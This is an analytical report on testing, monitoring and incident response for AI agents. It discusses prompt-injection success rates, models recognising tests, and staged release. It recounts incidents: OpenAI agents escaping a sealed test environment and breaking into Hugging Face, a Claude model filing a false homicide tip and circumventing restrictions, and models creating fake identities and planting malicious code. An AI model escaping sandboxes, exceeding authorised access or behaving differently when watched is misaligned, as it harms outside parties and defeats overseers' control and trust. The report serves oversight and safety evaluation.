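An agent's success rate depends on what the testers count as success. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports a test of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running the Fable 5.2 model. The agent's code worked in 64.8% of tasks but passed the security tests in only 36.9%. Compared with the previous version, the agent was 72% cheaper and its median time per task fell from 7.2 minutes to 1.9, while its security score stayed level. Endor Labs sells security tools and so has an interest in finding insecure code, but scoring security separately is useful because a buyer who measured only speed, cost and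 working code would see a large improvement and miss the lack of progress on security.

Policy tests need legitimate requests as well as forbidden ones. If every simulated customer asks for a refund too late, an agent that refuses all refunds will get a perfect score. Refusal tests have the same problem, so developers report results for both kinds of request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. A deployer that relies on this result should check which of those safeguards its own product includes.

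Anthropic also tests what a model could do if its refusals failed. It asked a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. This version did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The result measures capability and doesn't estimate how often the released model would agree to such a job.

The tests of unauthorised action in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examine whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews, whether it leaves a planted temptation alone during a difficult hacking exercise, and whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken. In realistic browsing and office settings, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls.

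A program can check many outcomes by comparing the database and the outbox before and after a run. It can't easily judge whether a reply to a complaint is honest, so testers often have another language model grade it. El Filali and Bedar warn that this brings the grader's biases into the results. They also regard reading the logs by hand as the most important part of evaluation, because some failures come from the test itself. For example, a task might not say where to save a file, and the agent would fail if it chose a different location from the one the grader checks.

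### What developers found and what they released

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has one of the clearest comparisons of agents with and without safeguards. Testers tried to hijack agents that were using a web browser. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card, reports 148 cases for Mythos Preview, and the percentages for the two older models are consistent with the same total.

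| Model | Successful attacks without safeguards | Successful attacks with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 119 of 148 (80.4%) | 11 of 148 (7.4%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82 of 148 (55.4%) | 6 of 148 (4.1%) |
| Mythos Preview | 1 of 148 (0.7%) | 0 of 148 (0%) |

For Opus 4.6, the safeguards stopped 108 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A company that used the model without them would have had an agent much more vulnerable to attack than the one Anthropic sold. Mythos Preview resisted almost all attacks without the safeguards, so its test shows little about whether they work. *Overview*, another page of the same summary, reports that Mythos Preview's rate of destructive actions had also fallen to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier.

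Anthropic nevertheless kept Mythos Preview from general release. Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that releasing it would have let anyone with a credit card find unknown security flaws in nearly all important software. The company did not let good results on one danger outweigh bad results on another, and release decisions should work this way.

No attacks on Anthropic's later model Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reports. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Opus 5, and its software now uses the model to answer biology requests that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 block.

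OpenAI tested whether its models stay within their instructions during security work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. But Socket points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out less flattering findings from outside evaluators, which are in the system card. In the evaluators' simulations, Astra created fake identities and tried to plant malicious code in other people's software projects. Both results can hold, because a model can respect a clearly marked target in one exercise and behave badly in a situation with different incentives. OpenAI released Astra in September with stronger protections against cyber abuse and unauthorised actions.

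The newest releases also grant access according to danger. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Anthropic reported fewer escapes from sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) in controlled tests of Mythos 5.2.

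Safeguards can also block legitimate requests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust, but a weaker filter would also block fewer requests. To check, testers would need to run the same malicious requests against both versions.

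OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Both are rated "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical, but the rating raises the protections it requires, so the release depends on how well OpenAI has tested those protections.

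### Repeated runs and zero failures

If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds in 95% of them has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of succeeding ten times in a row. A company whose agent handles ten complaints an hour should therefore expect at least one failure in about 40% of hours.

Test reports can hide an agent's inconsistency by counting a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. An agent with a 50% success rate will succeed at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time, but will succeed in all ten only 0.1% of the time. The first figure matters to a programmer who can try again and keep the best result, but the second matters for an agent that sends rejection emails, because each applicant gets only one decision.

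The 60% figure applies only if failures are random. An agent might instead handle 95% of complaints perfectly and always fail on the other 5%, such as those in Portuguese. Ten attempts at the same complaint would then either all succeed or all fail. Testers can distinguish random failures from systematic ones by running each task several times. Random failures call for a second check, whereas the company can fix a systematic failure or keep those tasks away from the agent.

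An agent that passes every test may still fail many times in use. Suppose it completes 300 independent trials without deleting anything it shouldn't. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have a clean record with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The upper limit on its failure rate is therefore about 1%, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this limit. For a million similar actions, the upper limit is about 10,000 failures, though the true number could be zero.

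By the same calculation, the true attack success rate for Opus 5 could be as high as 2.3%, even though no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. For Mythos Preview, one attack succeeded in 148 scenarios without safeguards and none succeeded in 148 with them, so the true rates could be as high as 3.2% and 2.0%, respectively. A difference of one success is far too small to credit to the safeguards. OpenAI reported a 0% rate for Astra, but how high the true rate could be depends on the number of trials. If there were 30, it could be nearly 10%.

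All these limits hold only if the trials resemble the agent's real work, and lowering them quickly becomes expensive. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. A company that can't tolerate even one deleted customer database should remove the agent's permission to delete it, which is cheaper and much more certain than trying to prove by testing that the agent won't.

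### Measuring risks to human rights

So far, tests have mostly measured whether an agent does its job and resists misuse. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) sets out a way to test models for risks to particular rights, using scale, scope and remediability from the UN Guiding Principles.

Evaluators first choose a real setting and identify the tasks in which a model's output could affect someone's rights. They prioritize tasks that reach many people or vulnerable groups. They then design measures, using the share of harmful outputs as a proxy for likelihood, a severity score for scale, and differences between groups to help capture scope. Finally, they interpret the figures for each right and consider how often people use the model for the task, because a rare error in a very common task can still harm many people.

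Raman and colleagues leave remediability out of the measures and consider it in the final step, because it depends on the organisation that uses the model. For example, an editor may correct a false sentence before publication.

In the case study, evaluators tested five publicly available models on political news. They asked the models to write about Donald Trump's false claim, made in a September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They varied the editorial stance and the angle of the story because real news outlets differ in both.

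For the right of access to information, the test covered three failures: repeating the claim without marking it as false, leaving it out or playing it down, and denying it without evidence. A cautious model might leave the claim out or play it down because doing so can appear safe. For freedom of thought, the concern was that a model might consistently present events from a partisan viewpoint. Inaccurate coverage could harm Haitian and other immigrant communities most, so the story also served as a test of unequal harm.

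One incident is enough to demonstrate the method and compare the five models on that story, but not to show how often any of them would mislead readers about other subjects, such as taxes or a war.

The larger gap for agents is that Raman and colleagues deliberately examine outputs rather than actions. A news agent might write an accurate article and then publish it under the wrong name, send it to the wrong readers or delete a correction. It might also publish without waiting for the editor, removing the safeguard that made errors repairable. An agent version of the framework would have to measure what changed in the world after each run.

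The hiring company could adapt the framework by using paired testing, an established audit method that Raman and colleagues mention. It would submit pairs of invented applications, identical except for the country of the diploma, and compare the agent's decisions in the applicant database. This would test the agent's actions directly, without relying on the reasons it gives.

Such a test needs a large sample. Suppose the company tests 100 applications with foreign qualifications and 100 without, and the agent wrongly rejects six in the first group and two in the second. The true rates of wrongful rejection could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13% in the first group and from 0.2% to 7% in the second, so the difference might be chance. If the company tested 1,000 of each and the agent wrongly rejected 60 and 20, the ranges would be about 4.6% to 7.7% and 1.2% to 3.1%, and the company could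 be confident that the agent treats the groups differently.

### Artificial conditions

Test tasks are usually tidier than real ones, where customers may write about three problems in one email, attach the wrong invoice or change their minds. Test results can also overstate a model's ability if the answers were in its training data. Endor Labs removed 63 solutions from Fable 5.2's results because the model had reproduced the original fix from its training data.

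Developers have responded by making tests more like real work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests in realistic work environments and a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. This is good evidence about coding at OpenAI but weak evidence for a company that uses an agent to screen job applications, because the tasks and the people affected are different.

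A deployer can test an agent under conditions closer to its own by giving it old job applications for which experienced recruiters have agreed on the right decision. The deployer could then run the agent alongside the recruiters for a month without letting it send anything. Connecting a test to the open internet would make it even more realistic, but the agent could then cause harm outside the test. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on the real GitHub site during a July evaluation.

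### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if it detects the test, and the developer may not know whether it did.

Anthropic tries to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit with interpretability tools, which translate some of the model's internal activity into a form people can read. A judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by cheema.

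Noticing the test could have made the model's behaviour better, worse or merely different, so these figures don't mean that it behaved well only because it noticed. Cheema objects that Anthropic publishes little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testing could greatly understate how often it will misbehave in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 43% of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of about 1.1%, little more than half the 2% expected in real use. If recognising a test does not affect how often the model misbehaves, the measured rate needs no correction.

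Anthropic's response is partly that a model should behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is watching. Its published principles for Claude allow the model to say it suspects a test, but encourage it to act as if the consequences may be real. This is a sensible aim for training, but it does not show that the training worked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

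Comparing misconduct in recognised and unrecognised tests would help, but the tests a model recognises are probably also the least realistic. It would be better to run the same scenarios with and without the obvious signs of a test, or to dampen the model's internal signs that it has recognised a test and see whether its behaviour changes. The second method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that buys an agent can only use the first, for example by mixing test complaints into ordinary ones during a supervised trial.

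### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker who fails once can reword the message and send it again. In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual rate was 63%, which suggests that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Testers therefore can't use a single-attempt score to calculate the risk from persistent attackers, and have to measure it by allowing repeated attempts.

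Safeguards help less against repeated attempts than against a first attempt. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Later models are far more resistant, but attackers will also be able to use later models, and a test based on a fixed set of known attacks becomes easier to pass as developers train against those attacks.

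Developers differ in how much they disclose about prompt injection tests. VentureBeat compared documents available by mid-2026 and found that Anthropic had published results for Opus 4.8 in four kinds of setting, with repeated attempts in several. OpenAI had published one score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks in a single setting, and Google had published none for Gemini 3.x. Anthropic's disclosure makes its weaknesses easier to see, but the absence of bad results from other developers is not evidence of better security.

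OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. To counter cyber abuse, OpenAI combines model refusals with automatic classifiers and later detection of suspicious activity. Several layers are better than one if they fail for different reasons. The complaints agent also needs a layer that doesn't depend on recognising an attack, such as a rule that it can send order details only to the address on the order.

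### Who sets the pass mark

The company that wants to release a model usually also decides which test results would stop the release. Even an honest team may find reasons to accept a borderline result when the launch date is near.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's judgements about its risk thresholds "a function of vibes". In this account, Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately more capable than the last, and then decides whether that is enough to cross a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good and agrees with the one on biological weapons, but wants Anthropic to say what higher score would have changed its decision.

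The sharpest disagreement is about AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. Mowshowitz objects, citing an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. For Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic had argued that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of research that it could attribute to AI, and that the model was far from replacing its researchers. METR's estimate is too close to a doubling to settle the question, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof, and Anthropic's policy lets Anthropic decide that.

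The developers can reply that they know their models best and that their thresholds sometimes constrain them. OpenAI's August pause in work on Astra is evidence that a warning sign changed a decision. But OpenAI also wrote the new safety and security requirements, judged when it had met them, and restarted the paused training run on 28 August. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders will trust such changes more if developers make them before they have the results the changes affect.

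A deployer faces the same temptation on a smaller scale and can deal with it more easily because its tests have simpler outcomes. The hiring company might decide to accept a wrongful rejection rate of at most 2% in each group. If it tests 1,000 applications from each group, 20 mistakes would appear to meet that limit, but the true rate could still be around 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the company should accept no more than 12 mistakes in either group. Someone who doesn't benefit from the launch should write down the 12-mistake limit before anyone runs the test.

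## Monitoring and incidents after release

The hiring agent could pass its release test with 12 wrongful rejections in 1,000 and still wrongly reject about 120 of the 10,000 real applicants it screens each month. It may also fail in ways the testers never considered. The company therefore has to keep looking for failures after release.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Starting an agent on a small share of cases limits the damage from common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose the hiring company receives 10,000 applications a month and gives its agent 1% of them in the first month, 10% in the second and all of them in the third. If a fault affects one application in 1,000, at random, there is about a 10% chance that the agent handles an affected application in the first month and a 63% chance in the second. In the third month, it will almost certainly handle several.

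A staged release can also miss a common fault that affects a small group. Only about ten of the first 100 applicants would have foreign qualifications. If the agent wrongly rejects 6% of such applicants, there is a 54% chance that it makes no such mistake in the first month. The company could include more of these applicants in the first stage and have a recruiter check every decision.

The company should also decide in advance what result would stop the agent from moving to the next stage, so that the agent doesn't advance on schedule regardless of the results.

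### What logs and monitors catch

An action log shows which tools an agent used, which records it changed and what it sent. With a good log, a company can reconstruct an event months later, but only if someone reviews the log. Anthropic's logs contained a false murder tip, described below, for ten weeks before anyone found it.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that an examiner looking at the monitoring of agents inside AI companies should ask whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly. Harm can get through if the answer to any of these questions is no.

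According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a good way to find common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If three runs in 141,000 contain a serious incident, a reviewer who reads a random 1% has a 97% chance of missing all three.

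An automatic monitor can read everything, but it produces false alarms. Suppose the complaints agent takes 100,000 actions a month, of which 20 are seriously wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 18 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A reviewer would have to check about 57 flags for each real problem, and might well start dismissing them by habit. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments (the simulated tasks a model practises on). Those environments stayed in use longer than they should have, and Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

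A monitor can also block an action before it takes effect. After several incidents in summer 2026, Anthropic built one for its tests that detects attempts to probe or escape the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms from such a monitor interrupt legitimate work, so blocking is easiest to justify where a delay does little harm, such as when a rejection email waits an hour for review.

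| Measure | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual release | Common faults, while they affect few people | Rare faults and faults that affect small groups |
| Action log | The course of an event, once someone investigates | The effect on people outside the company |
| Automatic monitor | Patterns its designers expected | New kinds of failure, and bad decisions that look routine |
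| Human review of flags | False alarms, and problems that depend on context | Anything the monitor did not flag |
| Random checks | Ordinary mistakes and how often they happen | Rare disasters |
| Complaints | Harm that people notice and can trace to the company | Harm that people don't know about |

### Tightening limits and switching an agent off

A company that sees a warning sign can often restrict an agent without stopping it. The hiring agent could keep forwarding promising applications while recruiters take over all rejections. The complaints agent could lose its permission to issue refunds but continue to draft replies. The company can take these steps faster if it has decided beforehand which signal triggers which limit and who may impose it.

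OpenAI adopted a strict rule for its internal research after its models broke into another company's systems. Staff are now called at any hour to respond to the most severe alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing by default is sensible when an agent can do a lot in a few hours. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

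Switching an agent off can be difficult. On 20 July, OpenAI began disabling the evaluation behind the break-in, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models responsible. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which it had only just identified. Staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. A company needs to know where every copy of an agent runs and what access each copy has, including access the agent has given itself.

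Switching off an agent also requires people who can take over its work. If a company has dismissed most of its recruiters, managers will hesitate to switch off a hiring agent that handles 10,000 applications a month, even when they have good reason to.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Monitoring detects events, so it can miss harms that develop gradually. In the workplace scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues generated, erroneous actions by agents were the largest category, at 31% of the total. Logs usually contain some trace of these actions, but they don't show the second-largest category, the loss of workers' skills. For example, a recruiter who approves a recommendation after careful thought produces the same log entry as one who can no longer judge a foreign diploma.

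To detect this loss, the company could have recruiters screen 50 applications a month without seeing the agent's recommendation, and compare their decisions with those of an expert panel. If the recruiters' error rate doubled from 3% to 6%, they would make about three mistakes a month instead of one or two, which could easily be chance. Over a full year, they would make about 36 mistakes instead of 18, which is much harder to dismiss. The company can therefore measure the loss only slowly, and only if it starts before the skills have gone.

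An agent can also cause gradual harm by pursuing a poor target. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic agent that is rewarded for the number of cases it handles and so puts off the difficult ones. Each postponement may look reasonable, so the pattern appears only if someone compares waiting times for easy and difficult cases.

### Complaints and remedy

People outside the company may notice harm that its monitoring was not designed to detect. The UN Guiding Principles say that complaint channels should be, among other things, accessible and predictable. To be accessible, a channel must be known to the people it is meant for, so a web form that rejected applicants never hear about does not qualify. To be predictable, it must have a clear procedure and indicate how long each stage takes.

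The number of complaints is a poor guide to harm. If 5% of the 240 people the hiring agent wrongly rejects each month complain, the company will receive 12 complaints a month. It should treat each justified complaint as a possible sign of a wider fault. If an applicant shows that the agent misread a Portuguese diploma, the company can search its log for every other rejected applicant with the same diploma and reopen those cases too.

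Users can't complain about a problem that is hidden from them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to certain requests without telling the user. The restriction targeted work on developing advanced AI, and Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Noqta, a technology site, it also caught harmless messages, including an immunologist's use of the word "cancer". The immunologist would have seen only a poor answer, with no reason to suspect a safeguard. Critics could object because Anthropic had described the restriction in its system card. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised and made the switch to a weaker model visible.

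Companies may also have to report incidents to the authorities. According to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the White House now requires AI companies to report security incidents. Such a requirement would apply to a break-in, but not obviously to an agent that wrongly rejects job applicants.

### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help them solve the test. OpenAI's technical report gives a detailed timeline of the incident.

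| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a shared internal service to exchange messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert follows the failure of the shared service. Staff find that agents have taken control of it, and take it offline |
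| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies connect the events |
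| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied some rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had sealed the environment partly to prevent uncontrolled internet access, but it had not foreseen that agents would cooperate across separate tests or find unknown flaws in the surrounding software. The barrier failed because the environment depended on a shared service that the agents could use to get out, and no independent second barrier stopped them.

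OpenAI's security tools raised two alerts before the break-in, and people investigated both, so the early press account that nobody was monitoring the model was only partly right. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding, not on research. The leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, although another team had seen such messages in May. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

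OpenAI and Hugging Face each first noticed the problem on their own systems. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its infrastructure before the two security teams made contact. Nobody identified the source until nine days after Hugging Face's live systems were first compromised.

The redress on record is mainly information and help. OpenAI told Hugging Face what it had found and, as Fortune (2026) reported, contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account of the incident. OpenAI also brought in outside investigators, though Charnock and colleagues note that their access was limited. These steps give some help to Hugging Face's security staff, but they don't compensate the company for its work or the owner of the private dataset for the exposure.

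OpenAI responded by narrowing network access, adding independent layers of isolation and extending its monitoring of models' reasoning to research. It also began to define which behaviour requires escalation, who may pause or end an activity, and who coordinates notifying affected outsiders. It was still developing some of these measures when it published the report.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging with hindsight. On 27 June, staff received an alert and let the test continue, so the new rule that staff should pause when in doubt may matter more than the extra monitoring.

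### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four groups of cases in which its models acted on real websites and servers without authorisation. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", notified each agency and briefed the White House.

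The best-known case began on 18 July, during an automated exercise in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the site had given no description of the perpetrator.

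Anthropic had anticipated that an agent could do damage on real sites. According to Bot Mutiny, its instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions. They did not rule out submitting forms in general, and a false witness statement can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person without destroying anything. Anthropic's list covered actions that are dangerous on almost any site, while the harm in this case depended on who would read the form. An assessment that started with the people the agent's actions could affect would have been more likely to identify this risk.

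Anthropic itself discovered the tip in the test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites a local television station. The police learned of the tip nine days later, on 7 October, and called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. A spam filter outside Anthropic's control had stopped it, so the low impact is little evidence of how well Anthropic had contained the risk. The redress Fortune describes is notice to the agencies and a promise to change the model's training.

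The incident led Anthropic to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring "reliably" catches such behaviour. This makes the tests less realistic, but copies of websites could replace the real ones without exposing people who never agreed to take part.

### A passenger misled by Air Canada's chatbot

Both incidents described so far happened during a developer's own testing. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is a better-documented example of harm at an ordinary deployer. The airline's chatbot answered questions but took no actions, so it was not an AI agent, but the airline faced the same issues of oversight and remedy that a company with an agent would.

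In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline did not grant the reduction after travel, as another page of its website explained. Moffatt bought tickets, applied for the reduction and was turned down.

The customer found this error only because he tried to rely on the answer. The airline later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but still refused the refund, and it argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812 in damages, interest and fees. The decision doesn't establish whether anyone had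 assessed the risk beforehand, but comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's published rules would have been an obvious test.

This is the only one of the three cases in which an affected person received money, and it took him about 15 months and a legal claim. He had a screenshot of the conversation. A passenger without a record would have had a much weaker case, so companies have good reason to give customers a copy of what an agent told them or did for them. The order helped only Moffatt, and the airline would have had to search its own logs to help anyone else who had received the same answer.

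### Why incident counts are not failure rates

Three reported incidents could come from 300 runs of an agent or from 300 million. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of runs in which the failure could have happened, which even developers with complete logs find hard to determine.

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models shows that such incidents can be hard to find. In July 2026 it scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million for review by Claude, which found the same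 four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, which makes the models look about 2,500 times safer than the first search did, although the models had not changed. Most of the added transcripts came from work in which a break-in was much less likely, so they enlarged the total without adding much evidence about the danger.

The rate was far higher in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and a hacking task, with its cyber safeguards switched off. It also counted any action beyond the scope of the test that affected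 real people or organisations, not only break-ins. The 21% is useful for planning a similar test, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would take such actions in an ordinary office.

Incident rates also depend on the unit counted. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of the summary of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model responses). An agent may need 100 completions for one task. If the rate were just under 0.01% and the cases were spread at random, almost 1% of such tasks would include one. The 0.01% figure also counts only the cases that monitoring caught.

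Incident counts can rise simply because companies use agents more. The average number of agent actions per Salesforce customer account grew by 31% a month, according to Salesforce data reported by the trade news site CX Dive. At that pace, actions would increase about 26-fold in a year. If incidents rose tenfold in that time, the rate per action would fall by about 60%. Salesforce's customers are not typical of all companies, but changes in use complicate any yearly comparison of incident totals.

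Incident counts also rise when companies start looking for incidents. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* notes that Meta then also revealed that its agents had hacked companies during tests. A graph of incidents by date of announcement would show a sudden increase in summer 2026, although one of Anthropic's cases had happened in January. A company that reports no incidents may have safer agents or may not have searched its records.

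Public databases have the same bias. As La Malfa and colleagues point out, they contain only harms that somebody observed, reported and made public. They omit, for example, an applicant who was wrongly rejected but blames bad luck.

When recorded incidents rise after a company installs a better monitor, it can run the new monitor on old logs to check whether the agent's behaviour has become worse or the monitor is just detecting more. Suppose the company recorded two incidents in January and ten in July, after the change, and the agent did about the same amount of similar work in both months. If the new monitor also finds ten incidents in the January logs, the agent has probably not become worse. If it finds only two, the agent's behaviour has deteriorated and the company needs to explain why.

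## Human rights assessments in practice

A human rights assessment should find harm before a system is in use, when the company has no incidents to count. A few companies have published enough about their assessments for outsiders to compare the findings with what the company did next. These assessments covered Google's tool for recognising celebrities in video, Facebook's social network in Myanmar, and the cloud and AI services Microsoft licenses to US law enforcement. None of these systems is an AI agent, but the cases are relevant to agents because each company chose its own assessor and much of the possible harm came from what other people did with its product.

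Companies also choose which assessments to publish, so these cases show how an assessment can succeed or fail but not how often it does. Two BSR publications from February 2025 differ on whether any have been published in full. BSR's guide to impact assessment stated that companies had not fully published any of the many standalone AI assessments done for them. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) said that "few" had appeared in full and gave Microsoft's as an example. "Few" is more accurate, since Microsoft's report had been public since June 2023.

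### Google's celebrity recognition tool

In 2019, Google was developing a service that would let media companies search their video for famous faces. It hired BSR to assess the service while the design could still change. *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019) presents the result as an example of building human rights into a product from the start. Only a four-page summary of the assessment is public, BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019).

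The assessors found no agreed definition of a celebrity, so a database might include children. Several companies may hold records of a performer's consent, which makes it hard to know what the performer agreed to. Fame can also make people vulnerable, for example if they face harassment over their religion or sexuality. The risk also depends on the footage, because searching a feature film for an actor does little harm, but searching closed-circuit television for the same person is surveillance.

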